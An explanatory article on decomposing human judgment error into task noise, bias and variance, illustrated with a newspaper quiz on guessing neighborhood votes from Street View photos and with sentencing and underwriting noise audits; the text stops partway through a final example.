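# Splitting human judgment error into bias, variance and task noise, and choosing a remedy from the result

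## The three parts of judgment error and the remedy each suggests

A bias-variance-noise decomposition splits the error in a group's judgments into three parts. Task noise is the error nobody could have avoided with the information at hand, bias is the further error the group makes as a whole, and variance is the error that comes from individuals disagreeing with the group. Statisticians worked out the arithmetic, machine-learning researchers used it to study trained models, and since 2022 researchers have also applied it to human judges. The decomposition is appealing because each part seems to call for a different remedy, and the total error doesn't show which part is large.

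Take a hospital department where several doctors read the same scans for tumors. The true diagnosis comes out later, and each doctor turns out to be right about 70% of the time. The head of the department has money for one improvement: a training course, a second reader for every scan, or a better scanner. The 70% does not help her choose. Here are three invented departments, all with the same doctors' score:

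| Department | Best possible reading of the scans | Majority vote of the doctors | Average single doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| B | 95% | 71% | 70% |
| C | 95% | 93% | 70% |

In department A, even someone who used all the information in the scans would be wrong on 28 patients in 100, and training can't change that. The doctors in department B mostly agree with each other, even when they are wrong, so a second reader would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes. In department C, a vote among the doctors would fix nearly all the errors.

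People in real groups tend to make some of the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining their judgments. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants working without AI help were right 67.8% of the time alone and 70.5% of the time when the researchers grouped them into committees that voted. If their mistakes had been independent, voting would have raised accuracy to 75.6%, so shared mistakes removed about two thirds of the possible gain.

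### What the parts are

A case is one thing to judge, such as a scan, and a judge is anyone who gives an answer on it, in a courtroom or anywhere else.

The split depends on the best achievable prediction, which statisticians call the Bayes-optimal prediction. It is the answer with the lowest expected error given only the information the judges had. Suppose that 80% of patients with a certain kind of scan have a tumor. The best answer is then "tumor", and a doctor who gives it will be wrong about one such patient in five without having made an avoidable mistake. *Trucks Don't Mean Trump* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which extended the three-way split to human judges, also distinguishes an answer that the outcome later contradicts from one that was wrong on the evidence, and only the second kind can be fixed by working on the judge.

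Task noise is the error that even the best achievable prediction makes, such as the one patient in five it gets wrong. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) includes a theorem that no predictor, human or machine, can get below this floor. The floor depends on the information available rather than on the disease itself, so adding a biopsy to the scan may remove most of the uncertainty.

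The other two parts, bias and variance, are measured using a group answer. Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, calls it the "main prediction" and defines it as the answer that differs least, on average, from all the answers given. Under squared error (the square of the gap between answer and truth), this is the mean of the judges' answers. Under right-or-wrong scoring, it is the most common answer. The mean may be an answer that nobody gave, as when two judges say 1 and two say 2, and the mean is 1.5.

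Bias is how much more error the group's answer has than the best achievable prediction on each case. If most of the doctors mistake harmless calcium deposits for tumors, the majority will be wrong on scans with such deposits, no matter how many doctors vote.

Variance is the extra error individual judges make compared with the group answer. If six of ten doctors see a tumor on a scan and four do not, the disagreement of those four with the majority is variance, whether or not the majority is right. Bias and variance together make up the avoidable error.

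In the table, task noise is the gap between 100% and the best reading, bias is the gap between the best reading and the majority, and variance is the gap between the majority and the single doctor. Department B loses 5 points to task noise, 24 to bias and 1 to variance, while department C loses 5, 2 and 23.

Variance is easier to measure than bias or task noise because it requires only several judgments of the same case, not the true answer. In an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described such a check at an insurance company. Executives expected their underwriters' figures for the same case to vary by about 10%, but they varied by about 55%. Measuring bias and task noise requires known outcomes and an estimate of the best achievable prediction. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) notes that machine learning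 researchers typically don't have that estimate. Domingos set task noise to zero in his experiments, so any unavoidable error was counted as bias. This was acceptable for his purposes because he was studying how bias and variance changed from one setting to another, but someone choosing between a course and a scanner needs to know how much of the error is bias and how much is task noise.

### The squared-error identity

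For squared error the parts add up exactly. Take one case. Let t be the truth (1 for a tumor, 0 for none), y one judge's answer, stated as a probability, p the best achievable prediction, and g the group answer. Then:

E[(t − y)²] = E[(t − p)²] + (p − g)² + E[(g − y)²]

In words, expected error = task noise + squared bias + variance.

E stands for an average over different things in different terms. For task noise, the average is taken over the outcomes that can follow from the same information, which here means all the patients with scans like this one. For variance, it is taken over the judges who might have received the case. Squared bias needs no average, because p and g are fixed numbers once the case is fixed. The left-hand side is an average over both outcomes and judges. For a set of scans, one calculates each term for each scan, then takes the mean across scans.

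The proof writes t − y as (t − p) + (p − g) + (g − y) and squares it. The three squares are the three parts. The cross terms average to zero because t − p and g − y each average to zero, and because the judge's answer is unrelated to the outcome once the case information is taken into account. That last condition can fail, for example when a doctor has met the patient and knows something that is not in the scan. The three parts then no longer add up exactly to the average squared error.

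For the scan with a 0.8 chance of a tumor, suppose half the doctors estimate the chance at 0.5 and half at 0.7, so the group answer is 0.6.

- Task noise: 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16
- Squared bias: (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04
- Variance: 0.1² = 0.01

The total error is 0.21, and scoring the doctors directly gives the same figure (0.25 for those who said 0.5, 0.17 for those who said 0.7). Averaging everyone's answers would reduce the error to 0.20. Teaching the whole group to say 0.8 would reduce it to 0.16, and lowering it further would require another test.

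### From part to remedy

Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues briefly propose a remedy for each part, also using the example of doctors who classify medical images. If the doctors lose accuracy mainly to bias, the hospital may wish to retrain them or replace them with an automated system. If they are accurate as a group but their individual judgments vary widely, it may need second opinions. If the images carry too little information, it may need another diagnostic method. The researchers call this an "actionable heuristic" and present each remedy only as a possibility. They measured the three parts but did not try any of the remedies.

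Adding more doctors of the same kind brings the average answer closer to g but doesn't change the gap between g and p. Retraining can close that gap. Neither remedy affects E[(t − p)²], which changes only when the information changes. A remedy aimed at only one part of the error can therefore reduce the total by at most the size of that part, so a department with one point of variance should not expect much from second readers.

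The actual improvement may fall short of this ceiling, because a large bias shows that the judges err in the same direction but not why. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues concede that poor instructions or a confusing screen can also produce systematic errors, and that their method cannot isolate these. Where those are the cause, a new form would help more than a training course and cost much less.

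One remedy can also reduce more than one part of the error. An automated system that always gives the same answer to the same scan removes the variance along with whatever bias it removes. In the interview with Nesterak, Kahneman recommended rules and algorithms to reduce variance, and gave the Apgar score, a simple checklist for the health of newborns, as an example. For harder judgments he preferred to keep human judges but have them follow a more disciplined process, such as assessing each aspect of a problem separately before forming an overall view. So replacing the judges is recommended for bias in one source and for variance in another, and second opinions are only one of several remedies for large variance. Matching remedies to the parts of the error seems more useful for ruling out remedies that cannot work than for choosing among those that could.

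### "Noise" and "bias" each have two meanings

In statistics and machine learning, "noise" is irreducible error, the part that nobody can remove. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) uses the word for almost the reverse, as when two doctors in the same city give different diagnoses to identical patients. Olivier Sibony defined it in a McKinsey Quarterly interview as "the unwanted variability in professional judgments". That is variance, which is often the easiest part of the error to shrink. A department head who hears that "noise" is her biggest problem would buy a scanner if she took the word in its statistical sense, but hire second readers if she took it in Kahneman's.

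Kahneman and his co-authors use the term "objective ignorance" for what nobody could have predicted. In a passage quoted by Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, they say that people who believe in very accurate prediction are denying this ignorance. But their error equation, overall error = bias² + noise², has no separate term for it. The equation measures each judgment against the true value, so on a single case anything that nobody could have known becomes part of the bias.

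Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses "noise" more narrowly, for only the variation in one judge from one occasion to the next, and counts lasting differences between judges as bias. Variation within one judge can be large. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Wherever you look at human judgements, you are likely to find noise*, report that when software developers estimated the time for the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71% on average. In the three-way split, both the differences between judges and the variation within one judge count as variance.

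"Bias" can mean two different things. Kahneman defines it as the average error. Averaged over all cases, this can be zero even when the group is wrong on every one. Suppose half the scans have a true tumor chance of 0.3 and half have 0.7, and the doctors always say 0.5. They are 0.2 too high on one half and 0.2 too low on the other, so their average error is zero. But the squared bias in the split is 0.04 on every scan. The split squares the gap between the group answer and the best achievable prediction for each case before averaging, so the errors can't cancel.

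It is the case-by-case meaning that matters for the diagnosis, and the difference is not academic. An overall lean is cheap to correct: one shifts every answer, or the cutoff, by the same amount. When Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues corrected the lean in their own data, the majority's accuracy rose only from 70.7% to 72.1%, against an estimated 75.2% for the best achievable prediction. Most of the bias lay in which cases the group got wrong. (Neither meaning implies prejudice, though prejudice can certainly produce bias in both.)

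### Where the split comes from

*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) traces the idea of this tradeoff in statistics back at least to 1952, when Grenander wrote of an "uncertainty principle" between bias and variance. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) introduced the decomposition to machine learning, where the "judges" are the different models that one learning method produces from different samples of training data. Geman and his colleagues also claimed that low bias comes with high variance, and this became the standard textbook view. Neal points out that the decomposition doesn't imply this, and he found that both fell as neural networks grew wider. So retraining a department's doctors to reduce their bias won't necessarily make them disagree more.

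Right-or-wrong scoring proved harder. Several researchers proposed versions in the 1990s, but each had some awkward property, such as a variance that could be negative. In 2000 Domingos gave one set of definitions for both kinds of scoring, with a formula in which scatter can reduce the error on cases where the group is wrong. James (2003), in *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions*, still found no universally accepted definition outside squared error. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues built on Domingos's version in 2022. They treated each person as one trained model and the majority vote as the main prediction, and applied the result to some 16 million guesses from a newspaper quiz about how neighborhoods had voted.

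## A complete example: guessing from a photograph how a neighborhood voted

In March 2021 The New York Times ran an online quiz that showed readers Google Street View images of American streets and asked whether each neighborhood had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election. Readers made 16,135,392 guesses about 10,000 images. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues used those guesses to split the error into bias, variance and task noise, then looked for the details in the pictures that had misled people. The quiz has low stakes, but few sets of real decisions include so many judgments on each case and a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

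### The quiz and the guesses

A neighborhood in this study is an electoral precinct, the smallest area with public election results, and it "voted for Trump" if he got more votes there than Biden. The Times drew 10,000 voters' addresses at random from a list of more than 180 million, according to its sampling note, which a participant copied into *This is not my beautiful house* (2021), a MetaFilter thread about the quiz. Places therefore appear in the quiz roughly in proportion to how many voters live there, so sparsely populated countryside isn't overrepresented.

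Each image drew about 1,614 guesses on average, so chance has almost no effect on the group answer. Another 1,600 readers like these would reach the same majority answer on all but the most evenly split images.

The correct answers came from election results, which don't depend on what anyone thought of the photograph. In medical imaging, by contrast, the recorded truth is often the consensus of several radiologists. Scoring radiologists against that consensus compares them with each other, so a mistake that most of them share counts as the correct answer and the bias goes undetected.

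The quiz recorded only a choice between two names, never a probability, so the researchers used right-or-wrong scoring for the individual guesses.

They first divided the images into four sets: 5,000 to train models, 1,500 to choose between versions of a model, 1,500 for trying things out, and 2,000 that they left untouched until the final results. People made 3.2 million guesses about those last 2,000 images, and all the accuracies below come from that set. A model tested on images it had learned from would look more accurate than it is. Since the model is the benchmark, the people guessing would then look more biased than they are.

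### Building the benchmark

The benchmark has to estimate, for each image, how often neighborhoods that look like the one pictured voted for Trump. If the estimate is above 0.5, the best answer is "Trump", even for a photograph that shows the only house with a Trump flag in a neighborhood that voted heavily for Biden.

They built the estimate in two stages. First they trained a neural network on 52,025 more Street View images, which had election results but no human guesses. They sampled voters' home addresses much as the Times had, and matched the new set to the quiz on vote margin and population density. They started from a network already trained to recognize ordinary objects in photographs. The network takes in views of a location in four directions and gives a probability that the neighborhood voted for Trump. It was right on 74.0% of the 2,000 held-out images.

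In the second stage they combined the network's output with the readers' guesses, using logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability:

estimated chance of Trump = sigmoid(α + 22.2 × f + 2.0 × h)

Here f is the network's output for the image, h is the share of readers who guessed "Trump", α is a constant, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the weights on the quiz's training and validation images.

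The benchmark includes the readers' guesses, even though it is used to judge those same readers, because it is meant to be the best prediction anyone could make from the image. A crowd may notice things that a network trained on a limited set of pictures does not. Including the guesses also makes the benchmark very unlikely to do worse than the crowd. If it did, a gap between the two would be poor evidence of human error.

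The two weights, or coefficients, test whether the network's and the crowd's predictions each add information. If the network's predictions added nothing to the crowd's, the network's coefficient would be about zero. It was 22.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.5 to 24.0, so the photographs contain evidence that the crowd misses or misuses. The crowd's coefficient was 2.0 (interval 1.5 to 2.4), so the crowd also saw something the network missed.

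The sizes of the coefficients don't show that the network is many times more informative than the crowd. Raising f by 0.1 multiplies the estimated odds of a Trump neighborhood by about nine, while raising h by 0.1 multiplies them by about 1.2. But a coefficient of 4 or 5 would have been enough for f if the network's outputs had already been accurate probabilities, so they were probably bunched in a narrow range that the regression had to stretch. Accuracy is a better guide to what the crowd contributed. The combined benchmark was right on about 75.2% of the held-out images, roughly one percentage point more than the network alone.

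Two checks suggest that the network's predictions are close to the best achievable. The researchers sorted the images into 50 groups by the estimated probability that the neighborhood voted for Trump, and the share that did so in each group closely matched the estimate. They also trained the network on sets of increasing size, and its accuracy levelled off before they reached the full set, so more pictures of the same kind would have added little. The researchers say they cannot rule out that a different kind of model would do better.

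### The three parts

The split now takes three subtractions.

| Who answers | Right on the held-out images | Points lost since the line above | Part of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows the result | 100% | | |
| Benchmark | 75.2% | 24.8 | Task noise |
| Majority of readers | 70.7% | 4.5 | Bias |
| Average single reader | 62.7% | 8.0 | Variance |

Task noise makes up about two thirds of the average reader's error, because one photograph of one address is weak evidence of how a precinct voted.

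The avoidable error is still large relative to the information in the photographs. About 55% of the held-out neighborhoods voted for Biden, so always answering "Biden" would be right about 55% of the time. The benchmark is 20 points more accurate than that, while the average reader is less than 8 points more accurate, and so used well under half of the available information.

Variance is the larger of the two avoidable parts, and the researchers conclude that having several people judge each image would bring a considerable improvement. The full 8 points belong to a crowd of about 1,600, though, and a panel of three or five would recover only some of them. (The 8.0 is also a net figure, because a reader who disagrees with a mistaken majority is right; the arithmetic in Domingos's formula keeps the two effects apart.)

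The 4.5 points of bias are the least certain figure in the table. They amount to 90 images out of 2,000, and the researchers give no margin of error for them. The majority's accuracy also varies with the set of images, from 72.4% on the training images and 72.7% on the validation images to 70.7% on the held-out ones. The bias figure is also a minimum, because any skill the benchmark lacks is counted as task noise when some of it is really bias. If a perfect reading of the photographs could reach 78.7%, bias would equal variance. So task noise is the largest of the three by a wide margin, but bias is smaller than variance only if the benchmark is within about 3.5 points of the best possible accuracy.

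The floor is also specific to this source of information. *GeoAI in Social Science* (2024) describes earlier work at Stanford by Gebru and colleagues, who collected 50 million Street View images covering 39,286 voting precincts, well over a thousand per precinct on average. Their software identified the vehicles and sorted them into 2,657 categories by model, year and type. A regression model then predicted voting from the vehicles alone, and in Milwaukee it was right about 85% of 311 precincts. That was a different election and a single city, so the 85% isn't directly comparable with the 75.2%, but it suggests that much of the 24.8 points comes from seeing only one location.

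### What misled the readers

The simplest possible explanation for the bias is an overall lean toward Trump. The majority picked him on 56.7% of the held-out images, but only 44.9% of those neighborhoods had voted for him. The correction described earlier, which here meant raising the cutoff until the right number of images were labeled "Trump", increased the majority's accuracy to 72.1%, recovering only 1.4 of the 4.5 points of bias. The researchers think the gain is small because guesses on images near the cutoff are so erratic.

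To see where the rest might come from, they looked for images on which the benchmark made a confident prediction and the crowd disagreed. For 21 held-out images, the benchmark estimated the chance of Trump at below 0.2, but more than 60% of readers guessed "Trump". Only 4 of these images (19%) showed Trump neighborhoods, so the benchmark's low estimates were justified. There were no held-out images for which the benchmark's estimate was above 0.8 and fewer than 40% of readers guessed "Trump".

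Pickup trucks appeared in 15 of the 21 images (71%), while the researchers counted them in 41 of 100 randomly sampled held-out images. The trucks may have misled people, since some readers had told the Times in interviews that they took pickups as a clear sign of conservative politics. But all 21 images also showed wide stretches of open sky with no buildings in the way, and trucks and open sky tend to occur in the same places. Twenty-one images are too few to tell whether the trucks, the sky or both misled people.

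Fixing these images would not help much either. If the crowd had switched its answer on all 21, it would have gained 17 correct answers and lost 4, a net gain of 13 in 2,000 images, or about 0.65 percentage points. Most of the bias must come from less dramatic cases, where the benchmark leans moderately one way and the crowd leans the other.

The researchers' second method uses all the images. Suppose two photographs have the same estimated chance of showing a Trump neighborhood, but only one has a truck in it. If more people guess "Trump" for the one with the truck, the evidence can't justify the difference, because the benchmark already accounts for the truck. The researchers applied this idea in three steps, without naming the features in advance.

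1. They fitted a smooth curve (a cubic polynomial) giving the usual share of "Trump" guesses for images with a given estimated probability.
2. For each image they took the residual, meaning the actual share of "Trump" guesses minus the share on the curve.
3. They trained another neural network to predict the residual from the photograph.

The residuals predicted in the third step had a rank correlation of 0.534 with the actual ones, so something visible in the pictures was systematically pushing people's guesses to one side of the curve or the other. To identify it, the researchers cut each of the four views into 16 squares, covered one square at a time with gray, and recorded how much the prediction moved. Patches of sky pushed the prediction towards Trump, as did other signs of thinly populated places, such as road edges without curbs. Census-style figures showed a similar but weaker pattern,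 in which denser neighborhoods tended to have lower residuals (a rank correlation of −0.234).

This method finds cues, but it can't measure how far readers lean toward one answer. If they guess "Trump" too often on every image with a 40% chance of showing a Trump-voting neighborhood, the curve is higher at that point and the residuals stay near zero. The method also can't show which image of a pair readers misjudged. They may say "Trump" too often when they see open sky, or too rarely when they don't.

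A cue can mislead people and still be useful. The Stanford work shows that vehicles help predict how a neighborhood voted, and population density does too. One participant in *This is not my beautiful house* reported scoring 68%, better than the average reader, by relying almost entirely on density, though a single short quiz is weak evidence. Readers seem to have given trucks and open sky too much weight, but a course that taught them to ignore both could easily leave them worse off.

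### Why not study the errors directly?

All this depends on the benchmark, which took 52,025 extra images and two models to build. The researchers rejected a simpler method because it attributes mistakes to judges who are doing everything right. That method trains one model to predict, from the image, the gap between what people guessed and what really happened, then treats whatever predicts the gap as what misleads people.

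The example has only one informative feature, whether a car is in the picture. Suppose 70% of neighborhoods with a car in the image voted for Trump, and 20% of those without. The best possible judges answer "Trump" whenever they see a car and "Biden" whenever they don't. Count "Trump" as 1 and "Biden" as 0. On images with cars, the judges always answer 1 and the truth averages 0.7, so the average gap (answer minus truth) is 0.3. On images without cars, they always answer 0 and the truth averages 0.2, so the average gap is −0.2. A model trained to predict the gap would learn that cars predict it, and it would be natural to conclude that people put too much weight on cars.

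Acting on that reading would make the judges less accurate. If they became wary of cars and said "Trump" on only half of those images, their accuracy on those images would fall from 70% to 50%. The judges have no bias relative to the best achievable prediction, and their errors, 30% on one kind of image and 20% on the other, are all task noise.

The researchers also trained one model to predict the crowd's guesses and another to predict the actual vote, then compared the image patches each relied on. Roads counted for more in the model of the vote, where two-lane highways with a double yellow line were the strongest sign of a Trump neighborhood, so people may have underused roads as a cue. But the models predict different quantities on different scales. If covering a truck moves one model's output more than the other's, it's unclear whether people misjudge trucks or the scales just don't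 match. This approach also needs a model that predicts the vote better than people do, which may not be possible with a few hundred cases instead of tens of thousands.

The residual method avoids the problem with cars because it compares images of equal probability. The researchers say that optimal judges would leave residuals of zero. This is strictly true only if the fitted curve can jump from 0 to 1 at a probability of 0.5, where such judges would all switch from "Biden" to "Trump". A cubic can only approximate that jump, so an analysis of very skilled judges would benefit from a more flexible curve.

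### Limits of the data

The readers chose to take the quiz, and the Times recorded nothing about who or where they were. They are probably not typical Americans, and their ideas about trucks and open country may not be typical either. A different group could have a different bias on the same photographs, but the task noise would be the same.

Readers also learned as they went whether they were right, but the data don't show the order in which anyone answered, so the researchers couldn't measure the effect of that feedback. The MetaFilter thread suggests that it had some effect. One participant reported getting better after starting to count recycling bins. Another had 7 right out of 10, began to suspect trick questions, and finished with 13 out of 22.

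Some readers knew the place and so, like the doctor who has met the patient, had information that isn't in the picture. One person in the thread recognized at least four of the streets, and another was fairly sure of having walked down the road in the picture. Such readers can't have made many of the 1,600 guesses per image, so their effect on this study is presumably slight.

The variance of 8.0 points also combines lasting differences between people with each person's own inconsistency. Readers gave too few answers each (a median of three on the held-out images) to separate the two. Pooling many people's answers reduces both, but the distinction matters to a department deciding whether to ask the same doctor twice or find a second one.

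The researchers came closest to testing a remedy when they computed the majority vote and moved its cutoff, but both steps only recalculated guesses that people had already made. Warning the readers about trucks and open sky before showing them new photographs might have improved their guesses, or it might have made them so suspicious of trucks that they started missing real Trump neighborhoods.

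## Choosing the cases, the judges and the measure of error

The newspaper quiz had a published election result for every photograph and about 1,600 separate guesses on each. Few organizations have both, so anyone who wants the same diagnosis for a hospital, a bank or a court has to set up similar conditions, and later calculations cannot correct mistakes made at this stage.

### A true answer from outside the group

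Each case needs a true answer from a source other than the same kind of judges, because their consensus hides the mistakes most of them share. Suppose five radiologists read the same 100 scans and the hospital records the majority's reading as the truth. All five are right on 80 scans. The other 20 show harmless calcium deposits, which four radiologists mistake for tumors and the fifth reads correctly. The four make no errors when scored against the majority, and their 20 mistakes appear only when biopsies later reveal the real diagnoses.

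| | Right, scored against the majority | Right, scored against biopsies |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 80% |
| Each of the four | 100% | 80% |
| The fifth radiologist | 80% | 100% |
| Average radiologist | 96% | 84% |

If the hospital scores the radiologists against their majority vote, the group has no bias. The only error is 4 points of variance, all from the fifth radiologist, so the hospital would send its best reader for training. If it scores them against the biopsies, the group has 20 points of bias, provided the scans contain enough information to tell deposits from tumors. The majority vote also does worse than the average radiologist when scored this way.

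Using a second panel of radiologists to set the correct answers reveals only the mistakes that the two panels don't share. If both panels learned in training to misread calcium deposits in the same way, the comparison won't show that bias.

True outcomes often arrive late and for only some of the cases. In a 2016 article in Harvard Business Review, Kahneman and colleagues point out that loan officers may wait years to see how an approved loan worked out, and almost never learn what happened to an applicant they rejected. A bank that tests its officers only on approved loans can't identify the good customers they turned away. Hospitals have the same problem, since doctors order biopsies mostly for scans that already look suspicious. Following up a random sample of the patients with "clear" scans would fill this gap, but it would take time.

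### Several judges on each case, working separately

Several judges have to answer each case without conferring. If they talk first, one confident person's mistake can spread to the rest, so the scatter shrinks and the shared error grows. The analyst would then conclude that second opinions are of little use, when independent ones might have helped a lot.

The judges also need the same information. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) asked 50 federal judges in and around New York to sentence the defendants in 20 real case files. To keep the information the same for every judge, they changed names, places and dates, and did not send a file to any judge who had sentenced that defendant or discussed the case with colleagues. In the first case the sentences ran from 3 to 20 years in prison, with a median of 10. In 16 of the 20 cases the judges disagreed about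 whether the defendant should go to prison.

Kahneman and his co-authors call an exercise like this a noise audit, using "noise" to mean scatter. An organization has many of its professionals judge the same cases and compares their answers. The best-known example also comes from American courts. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, interviewed 264 federal judges for about ninety minutes each in late 1979 and analyzed the sentences given by 208 of them. Every judge read the same 16 invented cases of bank robbery or fraud. Each case consisted of seven facts, such as the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime, and the judge chose the prison time, supervised time and fine. The average prison term was seven years. Kahneman (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'*, reports that two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years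 on average over the same crime.

The 2016 article by Kahneman and colleagues describes audits at two financial services firms. Managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 professionals in one firm and 50 in the other spent half a day putting a dollar figure on two to four of them. Everyone did this on the same day so that they couldn't tell each other about it, and nobody knew the study was about consistency. For each pair of employees, the researchers divided the gap between their figures by the average of the two, so $600 and $1,000 differ by 50%. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%. The average difference was 48% in the first firm and 60% in the second. It was about the same among people with five or more years in the job, at 46% and 62%.

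The insurance audit mentioned earlier, which found 55% differences, had much the same design. Kahneman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), recalls about 50 specialists pricing routine cases in which a financial firm wanted cover against fraud. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem With 'Noise'* illustrates a 55% difference with annual premiums of $9,500 from one underwriter and $16,700 from another.

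A percentage like this needs converting to a variance before it can be used in the split. If the answers to a case roughly follow a bell curve, the average gap between two people is about 1.13 standard deviations. A 48% gap then means a standard deviation of about 43% of the average answer, and the variance is the square of that.

People may not take the invented cases in such audits seriously. Andrzej Uhl, a doctoral student at Cambridge, calls their answers "cheap talk" because nothing depends on them, and what looks like inconsistency may be inattention. Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision‐making*, avoided this problem by studying Poland's judicial exam, in which 232 candidates had 390 minutes to sentence one offender from a court file of more than 100 pages, with their careers at stake. The candidates still disagreed widely. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology,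 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Inattention can't explain much of that disagreement. But these were candidates rather than experienced judges, and a single case can't show whether a harsh candidate is harsh in general or only towards this offender.

None of these audits can measure bias or task noise. An invented fraud risk never leads to a real claim, so nobody can find out whether the underwriters as a group charge too little. An organization that wants to measure all three parts of the error should run its audit on closed cases with known outcomes, and disguise them as Partridge and Eldridge did.

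### Level, pattern and occasion differences

The variance has components that call for different kinds of second opinion. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the ideas of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein to cancer treatment, gives examples. One oncologist may consistently outline larger areas for radiation than another (a level difference). Oncologists may respond differently to particular kinds of tumor (a pattern difference). The same oncologist may draw a different outline when tired or short of time (an occasion difference).

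Level and pattern differences come apart once several judges have answered the same set of cases. Here are three invented judges and the years in prison they would give:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Judge B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average for the case | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Judge A is on average 2 years harsher than the group and judge C is 2 years more lenient. The level variance is the average of the squared differences, (4 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 2.67. If level were all that separated the judges, A would have given 7 and 5 years, B 5 and 3, and C 3 and 1. A and B each miss those figures by one year on both cases and C doesn't miss at all, so the pattern variance is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 0.67. The two add up to 3.33, which is also the average squared gap between the judges and the group answer. (Panels this small need a correction.)

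The 0.67 still contains occasion differences, because judge A may have been in a bad mood when reading case 1. To separate them, some judges have to answer some cases twice. Half the average squared difference between a judge's two answers estimates the occasion variance. If the two answers typically differed by one year, the estimate would be 0.5, leaving 0.17 for lasting differences in pattern.

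In the 1981 study, the characteristics of the case accounted for 45% of the variance in prison time, the judge's general severity for 21%, and interactions for the remaining 34%. Most of the interactions were pattern differences, the largest of which (11.7% of the variance) came from judges who disagreed about how serious bank robbery is compared with fraud. Each judge saw each case only once, so the 34% also includes any changes of mind from day to day. Similarly, Partridge and Eldridge found in 1974 that almost all judges were severe in some cases and lenient in others. Replacing a few notoriously harsh judges would therefore have changed little.

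A much larger recent audit found a similar pattern. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, analyzed 239,521 ratings of published biomedical papers that 12,649 specialists had given on a recommendation website. In a simple model, the raters' general severity accounted for 26% of the variance and differences between papers for 18%. A second model let each rater give personal weights to qualities such as novelty, which the researchers inferred from tags the rater had attached to the paper. In that model, severity accounted for 11.5%, the personal weights for 49.5%, and papers and journals together for only 7%. When the researchers shuffled the tags at random, the 49.5% fell to 0.6%, so the model's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

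I'd still treat it as too high.

For the same model, the researchers also report another standard measure, by which raters and papers together explain 42% of the variance. This is hard to reconcile with a total of 68%. Raters chose which papers to review and wrote the tags themselves. The average paper had only about 1.2 ratings, which leaves little basis for telling a good paper from a generous rater.

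Percentages like these also depend on which cases the researchers chose. Clancy and colleagues used extremes, such as no previous arrests versus twelve arrests and four convictions, and such large differences raise the cases' share of the variance. The website contains only papers that some specialist already thought worth recommending, so its cases differ less and their share is lower. Judges could therefore disagree by the same amount in both settings and still account for very different shares. The diagnosis depends on the absolute size of the scatter, which an analyst can compare with bias and task noise on the same scale.

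### Showing some cases twice

People contradict themselves more than they expect to. Kahneman and colleagues report that when pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies on two occasions, the correlation between their two sets of ratings was only 0.61. Perfect consistency would give a correlation of 1.

Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, used repeated cases to find out why people fall short of the best achievable prediction. Participants watched a sequence of 2 to 16 cards at about three per second. Each card showed a tilted pattern, and a computer had drawn the whole sequence from one of two decks (three in a harder version) that favored different tilts. Participants then said which deck the cards came from. Because the researchers had designed the decks, they knew the true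 answer and could calculate the best achievable one by adding up the evidence from every card, so they needed no benchmark model.

In one experiment every sequence appeared twice, at different points, without the participants knowing. Someone who follows a fixed but mistaken rule gives the same answer both times, while someone who combines the cards imprecisely sometimes gives two different answers. The researchers estimated from how often the answers matched that fixed biases caused 33% of the shortfall with two decks and 37% with three. The rest, about two thirds, came from imprecision, mostly in weighing and adding up the evidence. Poor eyesight could not explain this imprecision. Participants could distinguish tilts of about 2.4 degrees when they judged only the last card, but eyesight alone would have had to be off by about 21 degrees to produce their mistakes on whole sequences.

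"Bias" here means one person's fixed departure from the best answer. When a group's error is split, fixed habits that people don't share count as variance, so variance would make up at least two thirds of the avoidable error in this task. It is unclear how far this applies to slower work. An underwriter with an hour for each case may be steadier than someone watching three cards a second, although the software developers whose estimates moved by 71% weren't in a hurry.

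Repeats work only if the judge doesn't recognize the case. Judges easily forget tilted patterns but not 100-page court files. When cases are memorable, the analyst may be unable to separate occasion differences from pattern differences.

### The measure of error

The split also needs a rule for scoring errors, and the same answers can show variance under one rule and none under another. Suppose three doctors look at the earlier scan, which has a 0.8 chance of showing a tumor, and put the chance at 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. Under right-or-wrong scoring, all three say "tumor", which is the best answer, so bias and variance are both zero. Under squared error, the group answer is 0.75, the squared bias is 0.0025 and the variance is about 0.027.

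Asking judges for a probability or an amount is therefore worthwhile, even if the final decision is yes or no. An analyst can convert a probability of 0.55 to "tumor" afterwards, but can't recover the probability if the judge only answered "tumor".

The choice of rule can also reverse a comparison between bias and variance. Suppose team A's valuers make only bias errors, with everyone valuing every property $2,000 too low. Team B's errors are all variance, with half the valuations exact, a quarter $3,000 too high and a quarter $3,000 too low.

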